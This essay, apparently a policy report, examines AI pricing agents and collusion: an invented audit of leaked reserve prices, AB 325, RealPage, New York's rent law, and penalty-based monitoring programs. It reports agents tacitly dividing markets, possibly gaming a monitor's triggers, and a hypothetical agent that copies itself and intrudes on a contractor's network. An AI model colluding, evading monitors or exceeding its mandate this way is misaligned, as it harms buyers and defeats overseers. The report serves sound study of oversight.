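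A second kind of evidence usually helps more. Suppose the auditor searches the flagged agents' files for a rival's private data, and finds it in 60 percent of coordinating pairs and 2 percent of independent ones. Even with the 425 pairs flagged by the poor test, this search leaves 27 coordinating pairs and about 8 independent ones, so 78 percent of the remaining pairs are coordinating. The second test helps only if its errors have different causes from the first test's. Another correlation test on the same bids would add little, because the shared supplier would cause false flags in both.

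All these figures depend on how common coordination is, which nobody knows in advance. A flag from the better version of the test would be correct only 15 percent of the time if 10 of the 1,000 pairs were coordinating instead of 50, and 82 percent of the time if 200 were. An auditor should try a range of assumed rates of coordination before relying on any single percentage.

### An invented audit

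Three rival firms, A, B and C, sell refurbished laptops through AI agents on a wholesale platform. Buyers post orders for 50 laptops at a time, sellers submit sealed bids, and the lowest bid wins. The platform publishes only the winning price.

All three agents run on the same base model. A and B also use the same integrator, while C built its own agent. A gave the integrator a private list of reserve prices, the lowest prices A would accept for each type of laptop. The integrator finished its work for A on March 1. On April 30, 60 days later, an engineer at the integrator copied part of A's configuration file, including the list, into B's prompt. The agents sent each other no messages.

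Over the next 300 auctions, the residual correlation is 0.38 between A's and B's bids and 0.06 between A's and C's. Unconnected pairs on the same model rarely exceed 0.15, so the platform opens an inquiry into A and B.

The shared integrator held A's private data, which justifies a demand for records. The prompt history shows A's list in B's prompt from April 30, and the access log shows the engineer opening A's file ten minutes before saving B's. The platform orders the integrator to remove the list but lets B's agent keep bidding.

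The auditor then reruns 40 of B's winning bids, each 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. With the list, the agent usually bids a dollar or two below A's reserve price, as it did in the real auctions. Without it, the typical bid changes in 36 of the 40 cases:

- In 30 cases the agent bids less, by an average of $15 a laptop. Knowing A's limit had let B charge more and still beat A. The buyers overpaid by 30 × 50 × $15, or $22,500.
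- In 6 cases the agent bids more than A did, so A would have won the order.

### Applying the two tests

A and B coordinated under a campaign-finance-style test. They are separate operators, and the platform requires them to set bids separately. Nobody made a request or held a discussion, so the finding depends on the common-vendor standard. The integrator's conduct meets that standard because it worked on both agents, updated B's prompt less than 120 days after its work for A ended, and gave B's agent private information that changed B's bids. The prompt history and the reruns together are strong enough evidence for a large penalty.

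If the integrator had finished its work for A on December 1 instead, 150 days would have passed, longer than the federal rule's window. But a platform that counts from the date the supplier deletes the old client's data would still reach the same finding, because the integrator never deleted A's list.

Under an antitrust test, there is no agreement between A and B. A did not know that B had A's prices, and it lost six orders as a result. B's contract with the integrator is an agreement, but one between a customer and a supplier. Nothing suggests that A and B had the kind of shared understanding that the Atlantic City hotels allegedly had about their pooled data.

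A and C pass both tests. Their correlation is normal for the model they share, and neither agent received anything from the other's operator. The shared model is not evidence of an agreement, and under a vendor standard it would matter only if the developer had passed on A's data or used it for C.

New facts could change any of the four findings.

| Pair and test | Finding | Facts that would change it |
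|---|---|---|
| A and B, campaign-finance-style | Coordinated through the integrator | A had already published the prices, the software never loaded the list into the model, or the bids stayed the same without it |
| A and B, antitrust | No agreement shown | Both operators knew that the integrator shared its clients' prices, and each kept its bids high because it expected the other to do the same |
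| A and C, campaign-finance-style | No coordination shown | The developer had fine-tuned C's model on A's bidding records, and this changed C's bids |
| A and C, antitrust | No agreement shown | One firm emailed the other a proposed minimum price, and both then kept to it |

### Who answers for it

After finding that A and B were coordinated, an auditor needs separate evidence of what each party did and knew to decide who is to blame. No law yet settles that question for AI agents.

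B deployed its agent to win orders, and the agent used the numbers in its prompt to do that. It can't pay a fine or compensate a buyer, so the only useful response is to correct it. The integrator should give it a prompt without those numbers and delete any notes it made about A's prices. The auditor should then check that its bids have returned to normal.

B's operator is harder to judge. Under the campaign-finance rule, the group that pays for a coordinated advertisement is responsible even if its vendor never explained where an idea came from. Applied strictly, the rule would make B's operator fully responsible for a list it may never have seen. Separating repayment from punishment would be fairer. B's operator should return the $22,500 to the buyers whether or not it knew about the list, because it has no good claim to money it made from A's secrets. A fine should require proof that it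 knew or that it ignored an obvious warning, such as a heading with A's name on it.

Chassang and Ortner explain why warnings matter. Suppose one pricing program earns a firm $10,000 and always treats customers fairly, while another earns $14,000 but overcharges customers in some markets. A court that cares about intent will be more willing to fine a firm for using the second program if the firm knew it was in one of those markets. They suggest that regulators could require outside audits in suspicious industries, so that firms learn what their software does and courts know that they learned it. They acknowledge that firms may avoid finding out. A platform could therefore require every operator to read and approve its agent's prompt, so that B's operator could no longer use its failure to look as an excuse.

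A's operator should not be liable, because it gave its prices to a supplier in confidence and lost orders when the supplier misused them. That would change if it had learned of the leak and kept quiet because B's higher bids made it easier to raise its own bids.

The integrator bears most of the responsibility. It had access to both clients' files, its engineer copied the list, and it could have prevented the leak by keeping the files separate. The fine should be higher if the integrator offered A's prices to B as a selling point than if the engineer copied the wrong section by mistake. Proof of the copying is enough for the lower fine, but the higher one requires evidence of intent, such as a sales email.

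The penalty should also be lower if the integrator reports the leak before anyone else finds it. The Federal Election Commission generally reduces penalties by 25 to 75 percent for people who self-report, and the Justice Department can decline to prosecute the first cartel member to confess. A similar reduction would be useful here because the integrator may be the only company able to see both clients' prompts.

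The developer of the base model did nothing wrong on these facts. It sold the same model to all three firms and had no part in passing A's prices to B.

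## Rules that do not require proof of coordination

In the invented audit, the platform needed the integrator's records and 4,000 reruns to prove that A's price list had changed B's bids. Few auditors will have that much evidence. Legislators, regulators and platforms can instead restrict the conditions that make coordination likely, such as rivals feeding private data into the same pricing tool. Such rules don't require proof that particular firms coordinated, but they may also catch firms that have done no harm.

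### California's AB 325

California amended its main antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, in October 2025 through a bill, AB 325. The bill deals with any "common pricing algorithm", which an analysis from the California Legislature defines as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. The definition does not distinguish public data from private data. Commercial terms include output and availability, so the law could cover a tool that steers rivals towards different areas, a risk that the law firm Steptoe describes.

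The law contains two prohibitions. The first, given in Counsel Stack's *California § 16729* (2026), bars using or distributing such a tool as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, so an accuser still has to prove an agreement. The second, quoted in a notice from the California Energy Commission (2026), applies to anyone who uses or distributes the tool and "coerces another person" to adopt the price it recommends, so the accuser has to prove pressure but not an agreement among rivals. A supplier that scores its clients on how often they reject its prices, as Cendyn allegedly did with hotels, might be coercing them, but courts will have to decide how much pressure is enough.

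AB 325 also made it easier to plead a conspiracy. The alleged facts must make a conspiracy plausible, but they need not tend to exclude independent action. *AB 325 and SB 763*, by Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, describes the result as "same prohibited conduct, new lower pleading standard". That description is accurate for the conspiracy clause, and the change should help more cases reach discovery.

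An earlier draft from the California Legislature (2025) went much further and banned any pricing algorithm that "uses, incorporates, or was trained with nonpublic competitor data". An accuser would only have had to show where the data came from, and a vendor that fine-tuned one bidding model on all its clients' records would have broken the law. The California Chamber of Commerce and 15 other organisations opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)*. Bloomberg Government's *Algorithmic Pricing Restrictions Pass California Legislature* (2025) reports that the bill's author narrowed it to protect typical business practices. A firm that willingly joins a conspiracy is still liable under one clause of the narrowed bill. The Office of Assemblymember Aguiar-Curry (2025) describes only the other clause, on coercion, when it says that a business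 is now liable only if someone is forced to follow the algorithm.

Some lawyers still find the wording too broad. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* points out that the law does not define "otherwise influence" and that "price" includes pay, so the law could affect how employers set salaries. According to the legislature's analysis, the law covers only tools that separate firms share, and a business can keep using software it built for itself. This is less reassuring for operators of AI agents, because most rent a model that their rivals can also rent. Two sellers whose agents run on the same model and read each other's published prices might both be using a common pricing algorithm, though they would break the law only if there were also a conspiracy or coercion.

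### The suit over California fuel prices

PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) describes one of the first cases under AB 325. In June 2026, a group of drivers sued Walmart, Marathon Petroleum, BP, 7-Eleven and other companies that together run more than 1,700 filling stations in California. The drivers allege that the companies used a Kalibrate Fuel Systems tool that adjusted prices automatically using confidential data the companies shared. They allege that the tool added up to 22 cents to the price of a gallon of petrol and 33 cents to a gallon of diesel.

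Plaintiffs now base their cases on who used the pricing tool, what private data went into it, and how much control it had over prices. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the Las Vegas hotels but left open whether it would have ruled differently if the tool had pooled confidential data or had binding control over prices. The drivers' allegations bear on both points.

The plaintiffs will still have to separate the tool's effect on prices from other causes. Fuel had already passed $7 a gallon in some areas during the US conflict with Iran, and every station would have reacted to that. The complaint estimates that each extra cent per gallon costs California drivers about $134 million a year. A 22-cent increase would therefore cost them about $2.9 billion, but the real loss would be smaller, because 22 cents is the highest increase alleged and other companies also sell fuel in the state.

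The lower standard for complaints may not help the drivers either, because they sued in federal court. Federal courts generally apply their own rules about what a complaint must contain, even to state-law claims.

### The RealPage settlement

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued the company and several landlords, alleging that the landlords fed private data into the software and that each understood the others were doing the same. Steptoe considers the case weakened by the department's concession that landlords reject most of the recommended rents for new leases. A trial would have tested whether such a loose arrangement was an agreement.

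The department and RealPage instead proposed a settlement in November 2025 that restricts the data RealPage can use. The software may not use rivals' current private data to set rents, and RealPage may train its models on rivals' private data only when it is at least 12 months old. RealPage also accepts a court-approved monitor and must give the department a written compliance policy, according to the law firm Patterson Belknap. Several landlords have separately agreed not to use pricing products that rely on rivals' sensitive private data. RealPage's monitor can find a breach by establishing what data went into the software and how old it was, without having to show that the landlords had an understanding or that rents were too high.

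Critics think RealPage's federal settlement was too lenient. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and Common Dreams calls the deal "corporate-friendly". Greystar, the country's largest landlord, and 25 other property managers agreed to pay $141 million to settle a separate class action, according to Newsday. A group of states is also urging the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement makes their claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

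The critics have a point about past rents, but the data rule would suit AI agents well because an auditor can use training records to check compliance. The 12-month limit, like the FEC's 120-day window, suits information that goes out of date, such as a landlord's vacancies. It is less suited to a pricing rule that a landlord has followed for years, because a model could learn the rule from old data and still use it today.

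### New York's law on rent-setting algorithms

New York's law took effect on December 15, 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025). One clause, aimed at suppliers, bars anyone from knowingly or recklessly helping landlords agree not to compete, including by licensing software that performs a "coordinating function", according to the summary in the New York State Senate's *S7882* (2025). Under another clause, a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such software's recommendations makes an unlawful agreement, according to the text in FindLaw's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units*.

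According to the law firm Rosenberg & Estis, software performs a coordinating function if it collects information from several owners and combines it into recommendations. Under the landlord clause, the state therefore has to prove that the landlord knew what the software did, or knew of a substantial risk and ignored it. It does not have to prove that the landlord expected rivals to follow the recommendations too, so it does not need to show the agreement among competitors that hub-and-spoke cases call the "rim."

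The clause also covers uses that antitrust law normally allows. According to CRE Daily's *Rent Pricing Lawsuit Faces New York Challenge*, the ban on pooling applies to any type of data landlords supply. A tool that averaged rents its clients had already advertised might be illegal, even if a small landlord used it only to avoid asking too much.

RealPage sued to stop the law, arguing that the state was banning advice, according to Perlman (2026) in *RealPage Defends Case Challenging NY Rental Pricing Law*. Attorney General Letitia James replied that the challenge would undermine antitrust enforcement and loosen long-standing limits on commercial speech, according to May (2026) in *RealPage rent-setting ban challenge could erode antitrust laws, New York AG says*.

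On September 29, 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni of the federal court in Manhattan blocked the landlord clause while the case continues. Devlin's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (2026) explains that Caproni treated the recommendations as commercial speech even though software generates them. A law that restricts commercial speech must reasonably fit its purpose, and she thought RealPage would probably show that this one did not. She called the decision a "close call", and Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* quotes her finding that RealPage was only "marginally" likely to win. New York has asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage opposes the request, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*. The order covers only part of the law, and that part was still blocked on November 3, according to PYMNTS's *Court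 Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026).

The ruling threatens laws that restrict recommendations more than laws against conspiracy or coercion, so AB 325 is probably safer. A rule limited to private data would fit its purpose more closely than one that covers public data. The narrower rule might still face a challenge, since RealPage objects in its complaint to limits on the "sale, disclosure and use of information".

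States may find disclosure rules easier to defend. In October 2025 the same federal court dismissed retailers' free-speech challenge to another New York law, which makes sellers tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price (Clark Hill, *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge*). By analogy, a state could require operators to disclose which pricing suppliers they use and what data they send to those suppliers. The First Amendment restricts governments, so a private platform has more freedom and could adopt New York's landlord rule for the agents it hosts.

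### Counting independent decision-makers

In the Ethereum auctions, honest bidders' bids were so strongly correlated that a correlation test could have missed a lot of harm. Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators count the independent bidders in a market, which they can do without accusing anyone.

The Herfindahl index is a standard measure of market concentration that adds up the squares of the market shares. With four bidders that each hold a quarter of the market, the index is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If two of them turn out to belong to the same operator, the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the index rises to 0.375 even though no bid has changed. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized bidders that would produce the same figure.

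Xu and colleagues calculated the index for 40 bidding identities on one day. They measured each identity's share by how often it had the highest bid, because the data did not show which blocks the sellers accepted. They next grouped the identities using two independent sets of ownership labels, then added groups of identities whose bids moved closely together.

| What counts as one bidder | Bidders | Index | Equivalent number of equal-sized bidders |
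|---|---|---|---|
| Each identity | 40 | 0.0655 | 15.3 |
| Each operator, from ownership labels | 23 | 0.2277 | 4.4 |
| Each operator or group with similar bidding | 20 | 0.2782 | 3.6 |

A market that seemed to have forty bidders was about as concentrated as one with four or five equal ones.

Bidding patterns can't replace ownership records. A correlation of at least 0.80 picked out 23 of the 24 pairs known to share an operator, but also 5.4 percent of the other pairs. In a market of 40 identities with 24 such pairs, that error rate would produce about 41 wrong matches among the other 756 pairs, more than the correct ones. With a stricter threshold, the method split one operator's five identities and merged two operators that the labels listed as separate.

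The figures cover a single day, and collecting more data would not easily fix that. The ownership labels depend on identifying winning blocks, and the longer dataset would have given worse coverage because it sampled few auctions and rarely recorded the winner's identifying code.

An auditor of AI agents also has to decide what counts as one decision-maker. Suppose ten sellers have equal shares, so the index is 0.1, and their agents use three base models, split four, three and three. Counting each model as one seller would raise the index to 0.34, as if there were only three sellers. That is far too strict if the link between same-model agents is as weak as the 0.053 that Xu and colleagues measured. With that figure, applying the earlier formula for independent judges to each group gives the equivalent of about 8.9 independent sellers. It makes more sense to group agents first by operator,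 then by any supplier that controls their prices or pools their private data.

Even finding the operator can be difficult. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who accepts Claude's offer to speed up a slow internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies. Months later, the FBI arrives because one of the agents used a defence contractor's network. It is unclear which agent was responsible or how many there were. The article distinguishes "thin" identity, which connects each action to a human, from "thick" identity, which divides AIs into lasting units with coherent goals that the law can reward or punish.

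The article's solution is an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. An action would count legally as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. An auditor could then trace every certified bid to an owner. The certificate would not show whether two A-corps used the same model or shared an integrator, so the auditor would have to get that information separately.

If an auditor needs only a count, a register of operators that lists their agents and suppliers would be enough, and letting AIs run companies would be a drastic step. Arbel and colleagues want to go further than a register because they expect agents to act in ways their owners can't fully control.

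Counting would require operators to reveal business relationships they now keep private. A cap on concentration could also punish a firm that had broken no rule, since running several bidding identities is lawful. A platform can avoid punishing such firms by using the count only to decide where to look more closely or where to encourage new sellers.

### Market investigations

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate a whole market instead of accusing particular firms. If it finds that some feature of the market harms competition, it can order changes. The CMA does not need to prove a common understanding, so it can act when pricing agents keep prices high merely by watching one another. Neither Section 1 of the Sherman Act nor AB 325 covers that conduct.

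Idowu and colleagues describe several changes to market rules that make collusion harder. Open auctions let bidders signal to each other and punish anyone who breaks ranks. With sealed bids, a cartel member can undercut the others without their noticing immediately. In a 2016 case about container shipping, the European Commission got the companies to stop publishing non-binding plans for future price increases, without fining them. That case used ordinary competition law, but a market investigation could lead to a similar order. New competitors can help too. Three French mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth company entered the market in 2012, then launched low-cost brands of their own.

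An authority might restrict how quickly sellers' AI agents can see rivals' prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports simulations in which prices rose much less when only one of two agents could see the other's past prices. But shoppers need current prices, and a seller's agent could pose as a shopper to get them.

The main objection is that such orders bind firms that did nothing wrong and may take away real benefits. The CMA itself says pricing algorithms can lower costs and help new firms enter a market. The authority also has to judge how a competitive market would behave, the same problem that makes courts wary of tacit collusion. A market investigation does not compensate customers who have already overpaid. But it imposes no fine for past conduct, so a mistake does less harm than a wrongful penalty would. It also avoids part of the problem with remedies that Turner raised,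 because a specialist regulator can change the rules of a market in ways a court can't easily supervise.

### Outside logging and sanctions

A platform could also penalise suspicious patterns automatically. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market with two firms and two goods. In each round, the firms' agents chose how much of each good to produce, and a good's price fell as its total output rose. The agents could not send messages, but they could collude by dividing the market so that each made mostly one good.

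The experiment follows an earlier study in which each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the price was 100 minus half the total output. If each firm maximises only its own profit, the cheaper producer of a good makes about 46.7 units and the other 26.7, which gives a Herfindahl index of 0.54. If they divide the market completely, the index is 1, which is 86 percent higher. The researchers graded each run from 0 to 4 by how far concentration and specialisation exceeded the competitive level. Concentration more than 80 percent above that level was enough for the top grade, "severe".

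A program outside the agents checked public results for high concentration, specialisation and quantities that moved together. It issued warnings first, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, and finally a suspension of several rounds. A firm that returned to normal output could earn credits towards lower penalties. The program followed published rules, sent the agents their status each round, and recorded every step in a log whose entries it could not change.

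The penalties are meant to make collusion unprofitable:

chance of a penalty × cost of the penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding

If colluding earns a firm an extra $300 and the program catches it half the time, the penalty has to be at least $600. The researchers ran 90 simulations under each of three sets of rules.

| Rules | Average severity (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
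| None | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban in each agent's prompt | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Outside program with penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% |

Penalties reduced average severity in all six combinations of models. The written ban had little effect on average, and it raised GPT-5 Mini's severity score from 2.93 to 3.60. In the pricing simulations from *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, an instruction to avoid collusion pushed the same model's prices below the competitive level. Whether a ban in the prompt works may therefore depend on the market.

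The improvement may partly reflect agents learning to avoid the program's triggers, because the program punished the same patterns the researchers used to grade the runs. The recovery rule may also have been too lenient, since a fined firm could meet its concentration limit at an index of 0.65. With the earlier study's costs and prices, that is about 21 percent above the competitive level, which is moderate collusion on the grading scale. Total profits fell by 16 percent, partly because of the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could game fixed thresholds, and they want to test markets with more firms and open communication.

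The program penalised or warned firms in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines in all. The experiment had no agents known to be competing, so it does not show how often the program would fine honest firms. Idowu and colleagues describe another simulation, by Chica and colleagues, in which collusion almost disappeared when learning programs faced a large penalty for charging more than the market average. In a real market, a seller with unusually high costs would face that penalty too. Idowu and colleagues also warn that harsh penalties could discourage useful cooperation.

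Gradual penalties reduce this risk. The program in the experiment refused 244 requests for a suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. A platform could also refund a fine if the operator shows an independent reason for its agent's decisions. The program relied on public market results, so a platform could use this method without reading private messages.

Penalties work only if they stay with whoever is responsible. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could change 1 percent of a penalised model and release it as a new one with a clean record. Fining the operator avoids this problem, but the platform also needs to know who is behind each account, or the operator could return under another name.
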